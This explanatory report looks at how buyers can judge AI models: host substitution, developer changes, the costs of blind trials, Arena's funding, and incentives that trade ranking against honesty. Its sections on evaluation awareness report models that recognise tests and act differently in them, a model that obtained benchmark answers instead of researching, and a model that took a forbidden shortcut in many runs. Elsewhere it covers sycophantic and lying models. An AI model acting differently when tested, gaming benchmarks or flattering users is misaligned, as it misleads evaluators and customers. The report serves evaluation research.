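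Honest hosts can look suspicious too, because they choose their own system prompts, software and settings, usually without documenting them (*API-TAIL*, 2026). An audit method in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It flagged 78% of cases where a different model was answering, but only 8% where the host had slightly changed the temperature, a setting that controls how much the wording varies. It also flagged 61% of cases where only the reasoning effort had changed. The retailer therefore can't tell from a flag which of these changes occurred, although less reasoning could matter to it as much as a different model.

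### When the developer changes the product

Buyers who skip resellers and buy directly from the developer still face the risk of change. Anthropic acknowledged in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that three of its own changes had made its coding tool worse for some users in March and April 2026.

| Start | Change | Effect | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Lower default reasoning effort | Users found the tool less intelligent | April 7 |
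| March 26 | A bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Forgetful, repetitive answers | April 10 |
| April 16 | A new instruction to keep answers short | Worse coding | April 20 |

Anthropic had announced the first change inside the product, but most users kept the new default. The deletion bug got past code reviews and automated tests. The company had tested the instruction to be brief for several weeks without finding a problem, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. The underlying models hadn't changed and API customers were unaffected, so a benchmark run through the API would have missed all three problems.

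Infrastructure faults have also affected API customers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that bugs in Anthropic's systems intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand. Nothing in either case suggests that it did, but a bad answer is just as much a problem for the customer when a bug causes it.

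### How well models recognize tests

Even a product that never changes may behave differently in a test than in real use. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell the two apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Needham and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 and found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The models did substantially better than chance, according to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026).

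A model can recognize a test without behaving differently in it. It can also recognize a test without saying so in its written reasoning, so counting the times it does say so gives only a minimum for how often it recognizes one. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found remarks about being in an alignment test in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognized fewer tests or mentioned them less often.

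Anthropic therefore also examines its models' internal signals. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that these signals largely distinguish tests from real use, though with only modest effects on behavior so far. For Claude Mythos 5.2, the company used a stricter measure. An investigator looked for signs that the model was treating a situation as a test, and an AI judge decided whether this had shaped a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of the audit conversations with Mythos 5.2 met this standard, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

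The 43% may include cases where Mythos's choice was harmless or even worse than usual, so it isn't the share of cases in which the model behaved well only for show. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model would have acted otherwise, which a buyer needs to know.

A model's recognition that it is being tested can also leave gaps in the public record. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests, according to the model's card (quoted in Willison, 2025). An outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on another leading model for the same reason.

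Recognizing a test can also affect a model's capability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-search benchmark and obtained the answers instead of doing the research.

### What happens without that recognition

Researchers can weaken the internal signals associated with recognizing a test and see whether the model's behavior changes. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave when tempted, according to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026). With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found modest increases in cooperation with misuse and with harmful operator instructions, and limited effects elsewhere.

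Anthropic offers two possible explanations in the Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real life than its tests suggest. Or reasoning about whether a request is a test may be part of how it detects misuse, so it would be just as careful with real misuse. Mowshowitz thinks it should not be hard to test which explanation is right.

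Not all models react this way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which adding or removing remarks about being tested changed the answers of open-weight reasoning models only slightly, if at all.

Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially in opposite directions.

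An informal experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), seems to conflict with this. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. But the line also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the result may fit OpenAI's finding about purpose. The result is based on a single task and a few days' work, and the researcher calls it very tentative.

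A buyer therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every safety score. The true score could be higher or lower than the reported one, depending on the model and what it infers the test is about.

Developers can reduce the problem by making tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue them. OpenAI reports that this has revealed blind spots in its traditional tests. The retailer can do much the same with its old support tickets.

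### What the retailer's own trial can detect

A trial in the retailer's own software would include its system prompt, settings, host and customer profiles, so it would reveal large differences from the published tests. Detecting smaller differences would take more data.

| Possible difference | Would a trial reveal it? | How the retailer could check |
|---|---|---|
| The host always serves another model | Usually | Compare answers with the developer's own service |
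| The host swaps a few requests | Rarely | Compare many more answers |
| Customer profiles increase false agreement | Yes, with enough tickets | Run each ticket with and without the profile |
| The product changes after purchase | No | Repeat the same tickets regularly |
| The model behaves differently in a staged test | Not from the staged test alone | Review real conversations |

The retailer would need about 600 tickets with profiles and 600 others without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false agreement from 22% to 29%, at the usual 5% significance level. Testing the same tickets with and without profiles usually takes fewer. To detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 87% after an update, the retailer would need about 1,800 tickets before and 1,800 after. If a host sends one request in twenty to a model that is right only 60% of the time, accuracy falls by 1.5 points, which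 would be too small to notice.

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that it is being tested, is a bigger problem for staged tests than for a trial with real customers. A model can recognize a test only from the input it receives. If employees review ordinary conversations afterwards, nothing in those conversations distinguishes the trial from normal use. Replaying old support tickets works nearly as well, though an outdated order number or a missing record could reveal the test. Invented customers with unusually dramatic problems are probably the easiest to recognize.

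But real conversations seldom include the situations that worry the retailer most. If employees check 1,000 conversations and find no lie, the true rate of lying could still be as high as 0.3%, which would be 300 of every 100,000 conversations in a year. Few, if any, of those 1,000 customers will have asked about a dangerous defect that the retailer would rather not discuss. The retailer would have to stage that question to see how the model handles it, and the model might then answer honestly only because it recognized the test.

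## Do buyers act on rankings, and who pays for them?

The retailer used Arena's ranking to pick a candidate and plans to test it on its own tickets. Large companies say they choose models in much the same way. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 chief information officers in 15 industries in May 2025. It found that companies increasingly used outside rankings such as Arena's as a first filter, then relied on internal tests and their own developers' opinions. One executive said that "you still need to assess yourself".

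A filter can affect purchases even if nobody buys the top model, because a company never tries the models it screens out.

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, January 2026) reports a survey of 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Of these companies, 81% were using or testing three or more model families. Less than a year earlier, the share was 68%. When an established supplier offered a suitable product, 65% preferred it, citing reasons other than test scores: trust, easier purchasing and a better fit with their existing systems.

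Some companies may never compare models, because the supplier of a ready-made application often chooses the model. In the 2025 survey, over 90% of respondents were testing such applications for customer support.

The investment firm a16z published both surveys and has stakes in OpenAI and Arena. The 2026 participants were not a random sample, and the firm warns that they may be further along with AI than most companies. Other figures on companies' own testing have similar problems. Maureen Zhang of Contrary Research cites a 2024 Scale report in which 72% of companies developing AI ran their own evaluations, but Scale sells evaluation services.

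### What buyers do

Executives may describe a more careful process than the one they follow, so usage records are better evidence. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) analyzed daily use of 249 models between January and April 2025 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models.

New models gained users quickly, and the initial jump leveled off within a few weeks. But they didn't always draw users away from the models they outscored. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of its predecessor fell, while use of OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models showed no obvious decline. Use of Gemini 2.5 Pro also grew fast but stayed below that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though Gemini led Arena in early April, scored 72.9% on a coding benchmark where Claude scored 60.4%, and had a list price for input that was less than half of Claude's.

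This suggests that developers don't just buy the highest score, but the comparison is uneven. Gemini had an advantage in the scores because it reasoned before answering, while Claude was tested in its mode without reasoning. Gemini's total usage was held down because OpenRouter at first offered only a free version with strict limits. Fradkin considers three explanations for Claude's lasting popularity: qualities that benchmarks miss, its brand, and better integration with coding tools.

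Price doesn't explain much of the pattern either. *State of AI* (2026), which covers 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, reports that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This figure comes from comparing different models, and expensive ones tend to be better, so it doesn't show how a price cut would affect a given model's use.

Companies may also stay with an older model because they have already checked it. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) finds that three families received 70% of requests among the frequently used open-weight models it compares. It suggests that a version can remain in use after stronger ones appear because it has passed a company's own tests. Executives in the 2026 survey gave a similar reason for keeping older OpenAI models, saying these "work well enough".

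None of this shows how many customers a developer gains by moving up a ranking. A better model usually gets both a higher rank and more users, so the two would rise together even if no buyer read rankings. Changes in Arena's method would allow a cleaner test. When Arena introduced style control, some models moved several places overnight, although the models themselves had not changed. If their use then rose or fell compared with similar models, the ranking would be the likely cause. No published study appears to have tested this.

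There is even less evidence about consumers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) surveyed a fairly technical group and found that 82.4% of 170 active users had used at least two assistants, so many consumers can compare models by using them. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), ten people kept diaries for four days, and some switched models based on benchmarks. Most participants were technically skilled and in their twenties, and the researchers expect less expert users to follow other people's recommendations or stay with one model.

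### What a buyer's own trial costs

A company can check a ranking with a blind trial. A retailer, for example, could give two models the same old support tickets, remove the models' names from the answers, shuffle them, and have employees grade them against the returns policy and the order records.

Suppose one model handles 80% of tickets correctly and the other 85%. If each model gets different tickets, the number needed per model is about

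*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result is about 900 tickets per model. If both models answer the same tickets, and one succeeds and the other fails on 15% of them, about 470 tickets are enough.

A 5-point lead on Arena is a much smaller difference. It means winning 50.7 votes in 100, and detecting it would take about 38,000 votes between the two models.

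Most of the cost is labor. Grading 940 answers, two for each of 470 tickets, costs about $1,400 at three minutes per answer and $30 an hour. Arena lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 5 cents per task and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 1 cent, so running both models on all the tickets would cost around $28.

| | Arena's text ranking | The retailer's blind trial |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the retailer | None | About $1,400 |
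| Evidence | Usually thousands of votes per model | 470 tickets |
| Judges | Volunteers, usually on their own prompts | Employees with the policy and order records |
| What it can reveal | Which answers people like in everyday chat | Correct refunds, false statements, agreement with mistaken customers |
| What it can miss | Errors that voters don't notice | Rare lies, and changes after the trial |

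The sample is much smaller when the retailer tests for a particular trait. If customers state a mistaken belief in one ticket out of ten, only 47 of the 470 tickets can be used to test for sycophancy. That is enough to distinguish a model that gives in 20% of the time from one that gives in 50%, but not 20% from 25%. The retailer could detect smaller differences by including more such tickets.

Whether the trial is worth its price depends on the size of the business. For a retailer with 100,000 conversations a year, a 5-point improvement prevents 5,000 failures. If each failure costs $4 to fix, the retailer saves $20,000 a year. A small shop with 2,000 conversations would save $400 and could sensibly rely on public results. Even the larger retailer needs to narrow the list of models first, because grading 20 models on 470 tickets each would cost about $14,000.

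### Who pays for free rankings

Someone has to pay for the public results that the small shop reads for free. Esposito and Zhang describe a tester that chooses its investment *I* to maximize

*α* × *V*(*B*) − *C*(*I*)

*V*(*B*) is the value to everyone of a benchmark with validity *B*, *C*(*I*) is the cost, and *α* is the share of the value that the tester can collect as income. Because *α* is less than 1, the tester invests less than would be best for everyone. Suppose a new set of questions costs $2 million and saves buyers $10 million in bad purchases. If the tester can collect only a tenth of that, or $1 million, it has no commercial reason to write the questions.

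In September 2025, Arena began offering paid evaluations to model developers and other companies. Customers receive detailed analyses based on users' votes, along with samples of the underlying data and guaranteed delivery times. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that annualized revenue from the service had passed $30 million by January 2026. Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, says in *$100M in eight months* that it had passed $100 million by the end of June.

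Annualized revenue projects a recent rate over a full year, so Arena had not yet earned $100 million. Constantin (2026) notes in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that customers pay for what they use and that the chief executive acknowledges this income isn't recurring. Sacra infers from the rapid growth that most of the early revenue came from a few leading developers and large companies. If so, Arena depends on some of the companies it ranks, and an unhappy customer can reduce its spending immediately.

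### The lesson from bond ratings

Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds, have a similar conflict of interest. American agencies originally sold their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. The economist Lawrence White suggests in *Markets: The Credit Rating Agencies* (2010) that they may have switched partly because photocopiers had made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying.

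Moody's started charging issuers before Standard & Poor's did, which allowed researchers to test whether payment affects ratings. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. After Standard & Poor's also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose to Moody's level. The increase came in bonds with higher expected fees or lower credit quality, where the agency had the most to gain from giving generous ratings.

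*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) explains when reputation prevents credit rating agencies from inflating ratings. An agency that inflates a rating earns a fee now but risks losing future business if investors find out. Inflating ratings is therefore more tempting when many investors take ratings at face value or when the agency is unlikely to be caught.

Arena has less room than a rating agency to favor a paying customer. Rating agencies sell the ratings, whereas Arena sells private analyses and doesn't charge for a place on its public ranking. Users cast the votes, and a published formula turns them into scores. But Arena still decides which votes to discard, how often each model appears, which features style control covers, and when to retire a model. It could also help its customers as a group without altering any votes, for example by giving developers more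 private tests.

Arena has responded that it will evaluate every publicly released model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest". It has also promised to continue devoting a sizable share of battles to public and open-source models, keep important datasets public and offer flexible prices to nonprofits. In February 2026, Arena announced funding for independent research on evaluation, though researchers who accept the money also become dependent on Arena.

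Arena also has a strong reason to protect its reputation. If buyers stopped believing the ranking, first place would be worth less to developers and fewer users might vote. The public code and data strengthen this incentive, because outsiders can recalculate some of the scores and have already used Arena's data to criticize it. The incentive is weaker for decisions that leave no public record, such as how Arena handles private tests.

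There is no public evidence that Arena favors paying customers. Researchers could use Jiang and colleagues' method to check whether developers rose on Arena, relative to another ranking, after they started paying. They would need to know who the customers are and when each began to pay.

Adding more rankings paid for by developers might not help. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that the established agencies' ratings became less informative as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. By contrast, Xia (2014) found that Standard & Poor's ratings improved after an agency paid by investors began covering the same companies. A ranking paid for by buyers might have the same effect on Arena, but it would have to persuade buyers to pay when they can read results for free. Even selling to developers doesn't guarantee survival. 凤凰网's *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币*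 (2026) reports that Arena's rival Yupp closed in March 2026 despite having 1.3 million users and some paying laboratories.

### Should buyers treat silence as bad news?

Buyers might not need an independent tester if developers had enough reason to publish their own results. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Sanford Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Paul Milgrom, 1981) explain why developers might have enough reason.

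Suppose four developers know that their models lie to customers in 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of difficult cases. If none publishes its rate, buyers expect the average, about 19%, so the developers with rates of 5% and 10% gain by publishing. Buyers then expect an average of 30% from the other two, so the developer with 20% publishes as well. Only the developer with 40% has nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers can work out its rate from its silence.

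The argument depends on several assumptions, and model cards meet them only in part.

| Assumption | Does it hold for model cards? |
|---|---|
| The developer knows the result | Not always. OpenAI had no pre-launch sycophancy test when it updated GPT-4o |
| Publishing is free | Not quite. Details can help competitors or criminals, and published questions can leak into training data |
| The developer can't mislead | Only partly. It often designs, runs and grades the test |
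| Buyers notice missing results and draw the right conclusion | Doubtful |
| Buyers agree on which result is better | Mostly for lying, less so for refusals |

The developer with the worst result can benefit from withholding it if buyers are unsure whether it ran the test. Suppose buyers think there is a 50% chance that each of the four developers tested for lying. A developer might then be silent because it got a bad result or because it has no result. If the three better developers publish whenever they have a result, buyers should expect a silent developer's model to lie 23% of the time. A developer that knows its model's rate is 40% therefore looks better by not publishing.

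Buyers may also be too trusting. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people who received no information about a hidden number guessed that it was better than it usually was. Similarly, *To Review or Not to Review?* (Brown, Camerer and Lovallo, 2012) estimates that withholding a film from critics before its release raised American box-office revenue by 10% to 30%. A company buying software has more time and expertise than a moviegoer, but it has to notice that one test is missing from a card that may run to hundreds of pages.

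A developer gains less by leaving a subject out of a model card when outsiders test for it. In March 2026, Arena published results from BullshitBench, which checks whether a model objects to questions based on nonsense. The results covered more than 80 models, and the share of answers with clear objections ranged from 2% to 91%. If a model is on that list, a buyer can look up its result instead of guessing why its model card omits the subject.

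### When rank pays and honesty doesn't

Publishing more scores can also change how developers divide their effort. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, 1991) studies workers with several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. If a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, teachers may spend less time encouraging curiosity. Paying more for the measured duty can leave the employer worse off.

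A simple version of their model applies to a developer that puts effort *a* into rank and effort *b* into honesty. Each unit earns *r* for rank and *h* for honesty, and the developer maximizes

*r* × *a* + *h* × *b* − ½(*a*² + *b*² + 2*kab*)

The number *k*, which lies between −1 and 1, describes how the two kinds of work affect each other. If *k* is positive, more work on rank makes work on honesty more expensive, for example because both need the same engineers. As long as the results aren't negative, the best choice for honesty is

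*b* = (*h* − *kr*) / (1 − *k*²)

With *h* = 4 and *k* = 0.5, a higher reward for rank has the following effect.

| Reward for rank (*r*) | Effort on rank (*a*) | Effort on honesty (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 0 |

The reward for honesty is the same in every row. The developer neglects honesty only because rank has become more profitable. Buyers add to the reward for chasing rank when they pay a premium for a trivial lead on Arena, so treating small leads as ties also lowers that reward.

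If *k* is negative, the two kinds of work support each other and the result reverses. Training a model to check its facts might make it more honest about what it knows and also win votes, since Prolific found that voters reward substance more than flattery. Training on users' approval is more likely to make the two goals conflict. Grok 4.1 became more popular and more sycophantic at once, which is consistent with a positive *k* but doesn't prove it.

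A defender of the market would reply that *h* isn't small, because buyers who are harmed leave. Most large companies in the 2026 survey already used several families of models, so they had alternatives. Among the 45 Claude users in *Beyond Benchmarks*, those who used more assistants tended to be less satisfied with Claude, perhaps because unhappy users were looking for a replacement. OpenAI also quickly withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, which shows that a developer will act when bad behavior is obvious.

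Honesty is mostly a credence quality, meaning one that buyers struggle to judge even after using the product, so many never discover that a model misleads people. Suppose a customer is worth $100,000 in future profit, has a 5% chance of noticing the problem, and would leave after noticing it. The developer then expects to lose $5,000 by neglecting honesty. If spending the same effort on leaderboard rank earns $8,000 per customer, neglecting honesty is more profitable. If audits raise the chance of discovery to 20%, the expected loss rises to $20,000, and working on honesty becomes the more profitable choice.

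Executives told Wang and colleagues in 2025 that switching models had also become harder, because AI agents need long instructions written for a particular model. And buyers can punish a developer only if a competitor does better. Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 models and found that all of them favored the user's preferred choice on average, so a customer who wanted balanced advice would not have found a suitable competitor among them.
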